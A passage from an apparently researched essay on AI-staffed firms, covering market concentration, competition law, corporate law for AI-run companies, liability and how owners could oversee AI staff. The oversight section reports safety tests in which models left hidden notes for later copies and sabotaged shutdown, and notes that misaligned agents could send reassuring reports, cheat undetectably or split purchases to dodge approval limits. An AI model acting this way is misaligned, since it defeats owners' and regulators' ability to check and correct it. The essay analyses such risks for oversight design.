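Growth in the whole economy could also make firms enormous without giving any of them a much larger share of it. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which world output grows by 10 per cent a year, from about $110 trillion now to $672 trillion in 2045. In 2045, each of the four leading AI companies takes in $10 trillion a year, about 14 times Amazon's revenue in 2025. That is 1.5 per cent of world output, compared with about 0.6 per cent for Amazon today. Competition keeps each company's profit to about 1 per cent of revenue, or $100 billion. Goldstein and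 Salib offer this as one plausible outcome among many, and it depends on rivals continuing to catch up.

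## What such firms would mean for economic concentration

An AI-staffed firm could be very large without having much market power, like the four companies in Goldstein and Salib's sketch, or have market power without being very large. Suppose an economy has 200 industries of equal size. A firm that supplies a tenth of every industry's output would produce 10 per cent of all output but face competitors in every industry. A firm with a monopoly in one industry would produce only 0.5 per cent of all output, but its customers would have no other supplier. A firm with monopolies in 30 industries would have both size and market power, since it would produce 15 per cent of all output and could set prices in all 30.

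Hadfield and Koh add that market power need not harm consumers. In the earlier battery and torch example, a merger of two monopolies cut the price of a torch from $80 to $60, although full competition would have cut it to $20.

Customers can also pay high prices when no firm is large. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite similar evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early to discover that undercutting a rival would be profitable. A developer might also sell agents that are good at keeping prices high. If hundreds of small firms used such an agent, the industry would look competitive by number of firms, but customers would pay something closer to a monopoly price.

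### From many specialists to a few broad firms

In *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) try to explain why internet companies have bought their way into so many markets. In their model of merging and splitting firms, mentioned earlier, each firm holds some scarce capabilities, which determine how well it competes in each market. Firms can also acquire capabilities that no firm yet holds. An industry structure is stable when no merger, split or acquisition of capabilities would be profitable. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm in a stable structure, and find that both rise abruptly as markets come to value more of the same capabilities.

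The mathematics of random networks gives a simpler picture of how a gradual change can produce a jump. Draw a link between two industries whenever a firm that does well in one already has what it needs to enter the other. A firm can then spread from industry to industry along the links. If the links fall at random among a very large number of industries, the biggest connected group grows like this:

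| Average links per industry | Share of all industries in the largest connected group |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | close to 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

A firm soon runs out of new industries to enter if there is less than one link per industry, but it can reach a large part of the economy if there is slightly more than one.

Hadfield and Koh expect AI to bring transferable skills and cheaper coordination, both of which would push an economy towards such a threshold. Transferable skills add links, and cheaper coordination makes it profitable to use links that were once too weak.

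The capabilities in the model are scarce, but Imas and colleagues stress that AI expertise, unlike human expertise, is not in fixed supply. A firm has little reason to merge with another to obtain a skill that both can rent. The model therefore applies best to whatever stays scarce when skills are cheap to rent, such as private data, advanced chips, licences and customers' trust.

Not every company has benefited from operating in many industries. Columbia Business School contrasts the break-up of old conglomerates such as GE, Toshiba and Johnson & Johnson with the rise of internet companies that sell groceries, films and cloud computing. The contrast fits the model if the newer companies' businesses share more capabilities than the jet engine and light bulb businesses did, but it does not prove that they do.

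Imas and colleagues also predict a sudden change. As AI agents become more competent, firms may at first shrink, because a human manager can do more with fewer people. Once agents coordinate well enough, a giant AI firm takes over. After that, firm size falls again, because fewer agents can produce all that the market will buy.

That last fall is in the number of agents, and it need not make the industry less concentrated. If customers want 200 units and each agent makes 2, the giant needs 100 agents. If each makes 20, it needs only 10 and still serves every customer. The giant earns no monopoly profit in this model, but only because Imas and colleagues assume that another firm would enter if there were a profit to take.

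### Outgrowing everybody else

A firm can reach a dominant share without any mergers if it keeps growing faster than everybody else. Let *s* be its share of output today, *g* its yearly growth rate and *h* the growth rate of the rest of the economy. After *t* years,

*firm's output ÷ everybody else's output = s/(1 − s) × [(1 + g)/(1 + h)]^t*

A firm produces half of the economy's output when the ratio of its output to that of the rest of the economy reaches 1. A firm with 10 per cent of output starts at 1/9. If it grows by 50 per cent a year and the rest of the economy by 5 per cent, the ratio rises by about 43 per cent a year and reaches 1 in a little over six years. The table gives the time for other cases, all with 5 per cent growth in the rest of the economy.

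| Firm's yearly growth | Years to reach half, starting from 10% | Years to reach half, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| 20% | 16.5 | 34 |
| 10% | 47 | 99 |

A firm that starts ten times smaller needs only about twice as long, so the difference in growth rates matters far more than the starting size. Nobody else has to become poorer for this to happen. After the six years in the first case, the firm is about twelve times larger and the rest of the economy is 35 per cent larger.

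Keeping such a gap open for six years is much harder than having a lead. If rivals copy everything the firm does with a six-month delay, they also grow by 50 per cent a year. The firm stays about 22 per cent ahead of them, but its share stops rising. To outgrow the world, the firm would need to keep widening its lead over its imitators, or they would have to lack something else they need, such as chips.

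The firm would also need inputs and buyers. Unless it became more efficient, twelve times the output would take twelve times the electricity. If it bought that electricity from outside, the seller would grow quickly too, and the rest of the economy would no longer be growing at 5 per cent. By the sixth year, outsiders would have to spend their entire income to buy everything the firm made. Much of its output would therefore have to go into its own expansion or to its owners. A firm that depended on selling consumer goods would run short of customers well before the sixth year.

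Countries can outgrow each other in the same way. In a passage that Dai quotes, Shulman imagined economies of brain emulations that double every few weeks. If a country with 5 per cent of world output doubled its output every month while the rest of the world stood still, it would reach half of world output in just over four months. Shulman thought that a country with such an advantage could quickly become economically and militarily dominant if the others lacked the technology or had banned it, though they might lift their bans to prevent this. The speed comes almost entirely from the assumed growth rate, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes more than twenty years to double.

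### What the record of concentration can tell

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their case for centralisation with figures on industrial concentration. In American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the average share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

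National figures like these can exaggerate how much choice customers have lost. Suppose each of 100 towns has four independent grocers of equal size. The country's four largest grocers then have 1 per cent of sales between them. If four national chains replace them all, with one shop each in every town, the national figure rises to 100 per cent, but every shopper still has a choice of four shops. Something like this probably explains part of the retail trend, because research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite attributes most of the rise since 1990 to retailers expanding into new areas.

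They also report that the ten largest American companies make up about 38 per cent of the stock market's value, twice their share in 2010. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, including profits earned abroad, so this figure reflects expected profits more than present output.

Several studies link concentration to information technology. Firms that invest heavily in it grow larger, much more in sales than in staff, and large investments in software tend to come before gains in market share. This suggests that software lets a firm repeat a successful way of working at little cost. Copying AI agents would do the same on a much larger scale. But firms that expect to grow also have more reason to buy software, so expected growth may explain part of the link.

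Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends need not continue as AI becomes more powerful, and there are particular reasons for caution with AI-staffed firms. Earlier technology made it cheaper to move information, but the staff who used it were still people with interests of their own. The evidence therefore comes from firms whose information costs fell while their incentive costs largely remained, and it is of little use in predicting what would happen to a firm with almost none of either. Access to the technology has also changed, since no corner shop could have afforded Walmart's satellite network, but a small firm can rent much the same AI model as a large one.

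Imas and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI models match or exceed people in many fields but have so far had no big effect on employment or market structure. They see leaner start-ups, fewer layers of management, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. Their model predicts this pattern for AI that is competent but coordinates badly, but one would also expect it if AI never did much to change the size of firms. A better test would compare industries that use AI heavily with those that do not, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose as future research.

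### Whether states would hand their economies to one AI

Dai's strongest conclusion, that a single AGI might control everything, depends on governments allowing it. Shah doubted that they would let a company gain that much control, because institutions already stop companies from gaining too much power. He worried more about governments themselves. He thought a government that used AGI to centralise power might be acceptable as long as voters could still remove it, but dangerous if they could not, for example because AI-made propaganda won every election for it.

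Dai replied that the institutions Shah relied on exist partly because giant companies are inefficient. Monopolies waste resources, so countries that restrain them do better. If AGI removed the inefficiency, competition between countries would start to favour those that let one AI run everything. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when it seemed the Soviet economy might overtake theirs. If one country let an AI run everything and prospered, others would find it hard not to follow.

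Shah accepted this for military competition but asked what else countries compete on. An inefficient country can carry on where an inefficient company would go bankrupt. Its voters may choose a new government, but that means governments compete to please voters, which he found much less alarming. Dai answered that inefficient countries would lose resources and bargaining power until they had little say in humanity's long-term future. Shah replied that governments would act on this only if they thought that far ahead, considered this argument and felt sure enough of it.

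In his last reply, Dai conceded that he had oversimplified. He now expected the early pressure to come from more ordinary sources, including authoritarian governments that already want control, countries with weak laws against economic concentration, rivalry for power and prestige, and war. The only opposing force he could see was political resistance in some countries. He thought that if those countries fell far behind, long-run predictions might as well ignore them.

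How much time a country would have depends on how far its growth would lag if it held out. If it grew by 1 per cent a year while the others grew by 3 per cent, its economy would halve relative to theirs in about 35 years, long enough for several changes of policy. If the others grew by 50 per cent a year, its relative size would halve in under two years. Dai's argument is persuasive if the gap is that large. But it assumes that one AI would run an economy better than many competing firms, and missing prices and shared errors are reasons to doubt that. A government would also have to weigh the risk that it could not reverse the decision.

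### How far competition law reaches

Dai and Shah also disagreed about whether the law would stop one firm from combining monopolies in different industries. Dai understood mergers to be illegal only if they might substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, which is the test in American merger law. Taken literally, that test might permit a company that makes all the batteries to buy one that owns all the hospitals, since they do not compete and each is already a monopoly. Shah guessed that courts would follow the spirit of the law, but said he would want to ask a lawyer or a social scientist.

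Competition authorities take an interest in such deals, which they call conglomerate mergers. The International Competition Network, which brings these authorities together, surveyed its members about these mergers for its *Conglomerate Mergers Project* (2020). Economists have also found ways such mergers can harm customers.

Chen and Rey (2026), in *A Theory of Conglomerate Mergers*, start from the convenience of buying several things in one place. Suppose a merged company sells phone and television services that work well together. Customers who value the combination will stay even if a rival is slightly cheaper. The company can focus on these customers and compete less hard for everyone else, which lets the rival raise its price too. Customers who want only phone service then pay more, and in some cases customers as a whole are worse off. This can happen without any rival going out of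 business, the danger regulators have traditionally looked for.

Bourreau and de Streel (2019) recommended in *Digital Conglomerates and EU Competition Policy* that authorities overseeing digital companies look beyond the markets for finished products. They wanted regulators to consider potential competitors, and to define markets for the ability to innovate and for inputs that a firm can share among many businesses. This approach would suit AI-staffed firms. The battery and hospital companies have no product in common, but both might need the same advanced chips, and a regulator that looked at chips would see a concentration it would otherwise miss.

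Even a strict merger law has a large gap, because it applies only when one firm buys another. Patel's firm could enter a new industry by copying a successful division instead of buying a company. A government would need other tools to limit that kind of growth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rules that separate parts of a business, limits on pooling data, and requirements that let customers take their data to a competitor. Where centralisation would have been more efficient, the public would give up some of that efficiency in exchange for the protection.

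Concentration may also appear somewhere regulators are not watching. Klein and Wieczorek expect many ordinary firms to become smaller, but they think AI developers and cloud companies may still end up in markets where the winner takes most of the business. Thousands of small firms would then depend on a handful of suppliers.

### From wealth to political power

Economic concentration can turn into political power through lobbying. Suppose a new rule would cost 100 million people $10 each per year and bring businesses $1 billion. Few people will campaign over $10. If ten equal firms share the gain, each is tempted to let the other nine pay for the lobbying. A single firm that receives the whole $1 billion has no other firm to leave the lobbying to. If that firm were active in most industries, it would also have a stake in nearly every law. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that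 American policy already follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens.

A company that ran a large part of the economy might also influence what voters learned about it, because AI systems increasingly choose, summarise and rank what people read. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that AI could reduce political participation more slowly through education, though they consider the size of this effect an open question. Educated populations tend to take a greater part in politics, and people might invest less in learning if AI reduced its rewards. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends more on whether those in control are accountable than on centralisation itself.

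Several proposals, none endorsed here, aim to spread the gains and power of such firms more widely. A social wealth fund would own shares for the public, and a universal dividend would pay everyone part of the profits. Other schemes would pay people for the data they supply or have trusts manage it for them. Citizens' assemblies would give the public a say in important decisions.

The value of a dividend depends on how much competition remains. In Goldstein and Salib's sketch, the four leading AI companies make a combined profit of $400 billion in 2045. Shared among nine billion people, that would be about $44 each. The amount is small because competition has lowered prices, so most of the gains have gone to customers. If the same companies kept 30 per cent of their revenue as profit, each person would receive over $1,300. Shared ownership therefore matters most when competition has failed.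 Who holds the shares also matters, since a fund that paid only the citizens of the company's home country would leave out most of the world.

Spreading income does not necessarily spread control. A fund might receive half of a firm's profits but have no votes, leaving the residual control rights with the other owners. If the fund did have votes, someone would have to cast them, and giving that role to the government would put the largest firm in the economy under the state. That is the arrangement Shah feared most if voters could no longer remove the people in charge.

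## Human oversight of a firm without human staff

Shareholders can use their votes well only if they know what their firm is doing. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects AI managers to know almost everything about the firm while its shareholders still know "roughly nothing". Shareholders would keep their legal powers to choose directors and sell their shares, but would find it harder to tell when to do either.

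Replacing bad management would also be harder. When an ordinary company dismisses its chief executive, it can promote a deputy who knows the business and disagreed with the old strategy. In a firm of copies, the deputy would be another copy, so to get a different judgement the owners would have to bring in a different AI model, which might be unable to use much of what the old copies had learned.

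If the copies were intent-aligned to the owners, they would report honestly and the gap in knowledge would do little harm. But the owners could not confirm this from the reports alone, because an AI with other aims would have a strong reason to send reassuring reports.

### What employees do without being asked

Human staff provide some oversight that nobody has to organise. An accountant may refuse to sign false accounts, an engineer may tell a journalist about a dangerous fault, and outsiders can tell from a wave of resignations that something is wrong. An AI-staffed firm would have no disgruntled employees, which Bostrom counted as an advantage, but it would also lose these checks.

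The more people a fraud needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to help or report it. If a fraud needs 50 employees, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. With 200 employees, the chance is 98 per cent. Identical AI copies that receive the same request would all decide the same way, so the chance would stay at 2 per cent however many copies the fraud needed.

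A developer could also make the firm more law-abiding than any firm with human staff by training its model to refuse illegal orders reliably. But this protection would depend on a single training process, and anyone who could change that process could remove the protection.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, the American law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018) argued that companies with no human controllers would be more ruthless than other companies, because software has no sympathy for people unless somebody programs it in. They would also be harder to deter, because the threat of prison, or of shame before friends and relatives, works on a person who runs a company but not on software. The argument applies less strongly to an AI-staffed firm with known human owners, although a court would still have to establish what those owners knew.

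### How much people could check

The owners could hire people to review the copies' decisions. If *N* agents each make *d* important decisions a day, and *R* reviewers can each check *r* of them, then

*share checked = (R × r)/(N × d)*

The table assumes that each agent makes 100 such decisions a day and that each reviewer can check 100 a day, spending about five minutes on each.

| Agents | Decisions a day | Share that 1,000 reviewers can check | Reviewers needed to check 10% |
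|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 0.001% | 10 million |

A law that required people to check a fixed share of the firm's decisions could limit its size. Ten million reviewers, for example, would need their own managers, and that human hierarchy would have all the coordination costs that the firm had avoided by using AI copies.

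Checking a random sample takes much less work, and it works well for common faults. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that affects a fraction *p* of decisions, reviewers need to check about 3/*p* decisions, however large the firm is. For a fault that affects one decision in 10,000, that means 30,000 checks, which 1,000 reviewers could finish in less than a third of a day.

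Sampling is poor at catching rare but serious acts. If reviewers check 0.1 per cent of decisions, they have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a single fraudulent transfer. Even if a harmful plan took 500 steps, the reviewers would most likely see none of them, and any step they did see might look harmless on its own. Sampling would not limit the firm's growth, but it would leave the owners exposed to the most damaging acts.

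### Using AI to check AI

AI auditors could read everything. If one auditor could check the work of ten agents, auditing would add about 10 per cent to the firm's computing costs at any size. This would raise *v* but not *k* in the earlier cost formula, so it would not limit growth.

Auditors could also direct human reviewers to the decisions most likely to be bad. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million daily decisions at the firm with a million agents are bad. An auditor that catches 90 per cent of the bad decisions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones would flag about 109,000 a day. Only 9,000 of these would be bad, but 1,000 reviewers could check most of the flagged decisions and find more than 8,000 of the bad ones. If the same reviewers checked decisions at random, they would find about ten.

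The calculation assumes that the auditor will notice problems and report them. An auditor built on the same model as the staff would share many of their errors. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other AI agents, but also warn that agents might cheat in ways people cannot detect. An auditor from another developer, working for the owners instead of the management, would reduce both dangers. But the firm would have to give that auditor access to its secrets, and somebody would have to check the auditor's work.

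Governments could use the same method. *Looking back from 2041* is a fictional scenario, not a forecast, in which Estonia uses automated regulators to keep up with automated companies. In most other countries in the story, regulators adopt new technology much more slowly than the firms they regulate. Slow regulators would be a serious weakness if firms grew as fast as Patel expects.

### Decisions reserved for people

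The firm could also require human approval for a short list of decisions, such as buying a company, retraining the copies or changing the audit system. This would let people stop a harmful act before it happened, provided they understood what they were approving. Waiting for approval would delay these decisions, and the firm might lose business to rivals that did not wait.

The effect on the firm's size depends on which decisions it lists as needing human approval. If people must approve every purchase above $1 million, the number of approvals will grow with the firm. If the limit rises to $10 million when the firm becomes ten times larger, the number may stay about the same, but the AI can then make much larger mistakes alone. The AI could also avoid either limit by splitting a purchase into smaller ones.

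Human approval does not always improve decisions. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each person or AI in a chain may correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. Suppose a human reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors but wrongly overturns 1 per cent of its good decisions. The review would cut an error rate of 5 per cent to about 3.5 per cent, but it would raise an error rate of 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

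In a fact-checking experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough was a nearly optimal compromise. This works for honest mistakes, when everybody agrees on what counts as an error, but it doesn't protect against an AI that is confidently pursuing its own aim. The list of decisions reserved for humans should therefore depend on how much harm a decision could do as well as on how sure the AI is.

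### Records and inspection

A firm staffed by AI could record every message and action of its copies, whereas people do much of their work in conversations that leave no record. Storing these records would not limit the firm's size. At 10 kilobytes per decision, 100 million decisions a day would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

The records are useful only if the agents cannot alter them. One method adds to each record a short code calculated from the record before it, so that an old entry, if changed, no longer matches the code in the next record. If an outside body keeps its own copy of the codes, the firm cannot secretly recalculate them. This reveals later tampering, but it does not prevent an agent from writing a false entry. It also does not stop harm as it happens, although it can help investigators find the cause.

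Investigators can inspect AI staff in some ways that would be impossible with people. They could restore a copy to its state just before a bad decision, change one fact and see whether it decided differently. Hadfield and Koh also cite research on using gaps in an AI's memory to test its alignment. If a copy cannot remember earlier tests, an inspector can put it in the same staged situation many times, whereas a human employee would soon become suspicious.

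These are good reasons to think oversight could improve, but they depend on inspectors understanding what they find. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody fully understands how large neural networks work, and that developers keep their data and training methods secret. They compare the access regulators might need to inspections of drug factories. But a drug inspector knows which rules the factory must follow, while governments do not yet know what to require of AI.

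An AI might also resist inspection. Hadfield and Koh mention safety tests in which one model tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself and another sabotaged its shutdown mechanism. An AI-staffed firm should therefore keep its records and its off switch outside its agents' control. Even a reliable off switch would be hard to use on a firm that produced a third of an economy's output, because shutting it down would stop that output.

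### Whether the law requires a human in charge

Company law appears to prevent software from running a company. The Delaware Code, the law of the American state best known for forming companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, or human being. *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC* notes that California and Nevada have the same rule. Daeenabi argues in the Hastings Law Journal that companies should be free to choose AI directors.

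However, Delaware requires a corporation to have a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or in the corporation's founding certificate. LoPucki tested this exception by forming a corporation whose certificate gave it no board and made another company its manager, and the state accepted the certificate. He concluded that Delaware does not require any human to take part in managing a corporation, though a state's acceptance of a form is weaker evidence than a court ruling.

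The limited liability company, or LLC, is even more flexible. Its owners, called members, can agree to almost any way of running it, including letting a program's output decide what the company does. Bayern (2014) suggested in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that the members could then leave, so that nobody remained to overrule the software.

The law professor Bayern explains how an LLC can continue without members in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). Under a model law that more than twenty states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but its operating agreement can change that rule. New York allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets. LoPucki describes another of Bayern's methods, in which two LLCs are each other's only member, so each has a member that isn't human.

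Courts might refuse to accept such arrangements, but Bayern doubts they could draw a clear line, because an LLC whose only member has promised not to interfere is hardly different from an LLC with no members. An AI-staffed firm would not need his more unusual methods, since one cooperative human owner is enough.

LoPucki and Bayern agree on much of the law but disagree about how dangerous companies without members would be. LoPucki reports Bayern's view that allowing them would have few systematic drawbacks, because software can already do much the same with one willing human partner. LoPucki replies that even an unscrupulous partner would refuse to do some things. He also warns that a company could escape a ban by moving to another state or country, and that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register.

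A rule requiring human directors may achieve little if they approve whatever the AI recommends. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warned that useful systems could make people complacent and leave the software in charge in practice. The rule would still give a court someone to question, but it would add real oversight only if the directors had enough time and information to disagree.

### New laws and proposals

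In 2026 Delaware and Argentina both considered new kinds of company for AI. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent would manage from day to day. Both authors have an interest in the trial's success, because Nay runs the company leading the project and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would sit on the committee that admits companies to it.

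An artificial intelligence company (AIC) would have one owner, either a person or another company. The owner would have to provide enough capital, and the AIC would have to log its activities and tell its trading partners that it was part of a trial. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The trial would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

The proposal uses several of the remedies described above, and a small trial could show how well they work. It would show less about overseeing a giant firm, because officials can suspend a small company without much disruption, and a committee that admits companies one at a time can examine each closely.

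Argentina's President Javier Milei promised "non-human corporations", but CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the "automated company" in the country's bill would need a human administrator to oversee it. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) adds that even the bill's most independent form of company would need a human legal representative and a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

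The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable person from a company's decisions creates the kind of gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, because officials would deal with a known structure instead of anonymous software. His reply is reasonable for companies that choose to register, but it does not address those that hide.

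The government later moved closer to its critics' position. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the leader of its senators announced in August that automated companies would need a responsible human or legal person. The newspaper concluded that this ruled out companies without human participation. But a legal person can be another company, so the final wording would have to ensure that a human was responsible for that company.

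Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that the bill was still in committee in late September. The academic proposal behind it had included insurance, supervisory bodies, an off switch and a committee of people who would share liability for the company's debts. Experts told her that the bill left these safeguards unspecified and that courts would struggle to establish fault when an algorithm had made the decision. She also cites the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that the risks are no longer hypothetical.

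The American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have taken the opposite approach and banned legal personhood for AI, which would let an AI hold its own rights and duties. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that these laws leave open whether an AI can run a corporation, which is already a legal person. An AI-staffed firm might therefore be legal in these states even though its staff could not be legal persons.

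### Who pays for the damage

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold someone accountable for what an AI agent does. The first is to register each agent to an identified human or company that is legally responsible for all its actions. Victims would then know whom to sue. But the law rarely holds people responsible for harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who tells an AI to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it will do.

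Strict responsibility could also limit the firm's size. A person who had to answer for a million agents but could check only a tiny share of their decisions might refuse the job or insist on a smaller firm. If the firm found someone with little money willing to take the risk, victims of a large accident would still get almost nothing.

Hadfield and Koh's second route is to make the AI agent a legal person, with assets that a court can seize. According to AI Frontiers, an agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might persuade it to obey the law even if it felt no fear. But legal rights might also help a dangerous AI gain wealth and power, and the overall effect on its behaviour is unknown.

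An AI-staffed firm could provide much of the second route without any new rights for AI, because the firm itself can own assets and victims can sue it. But a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a project has a 99 per cent chance of earning $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Counting the damage, the project loses about $5 million on average. For a company with $2 million to lose, it gains about $5 million on average, because others bear almost all the damage.

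A firm with more than $1 billion in assets would have good reason to reject the project, so the threat of losing assets can deter a large firm better than a small one. But the large firm could set up a subsidiary with $2 million and let it take the risk. LoPucki notes that some places register a new company within an hour, and that registration can cost as little as $70. To prevent this, the law would have to make the parent company pay for the damage, or require each subsidiary to hold enough capital or insurance to cover it.
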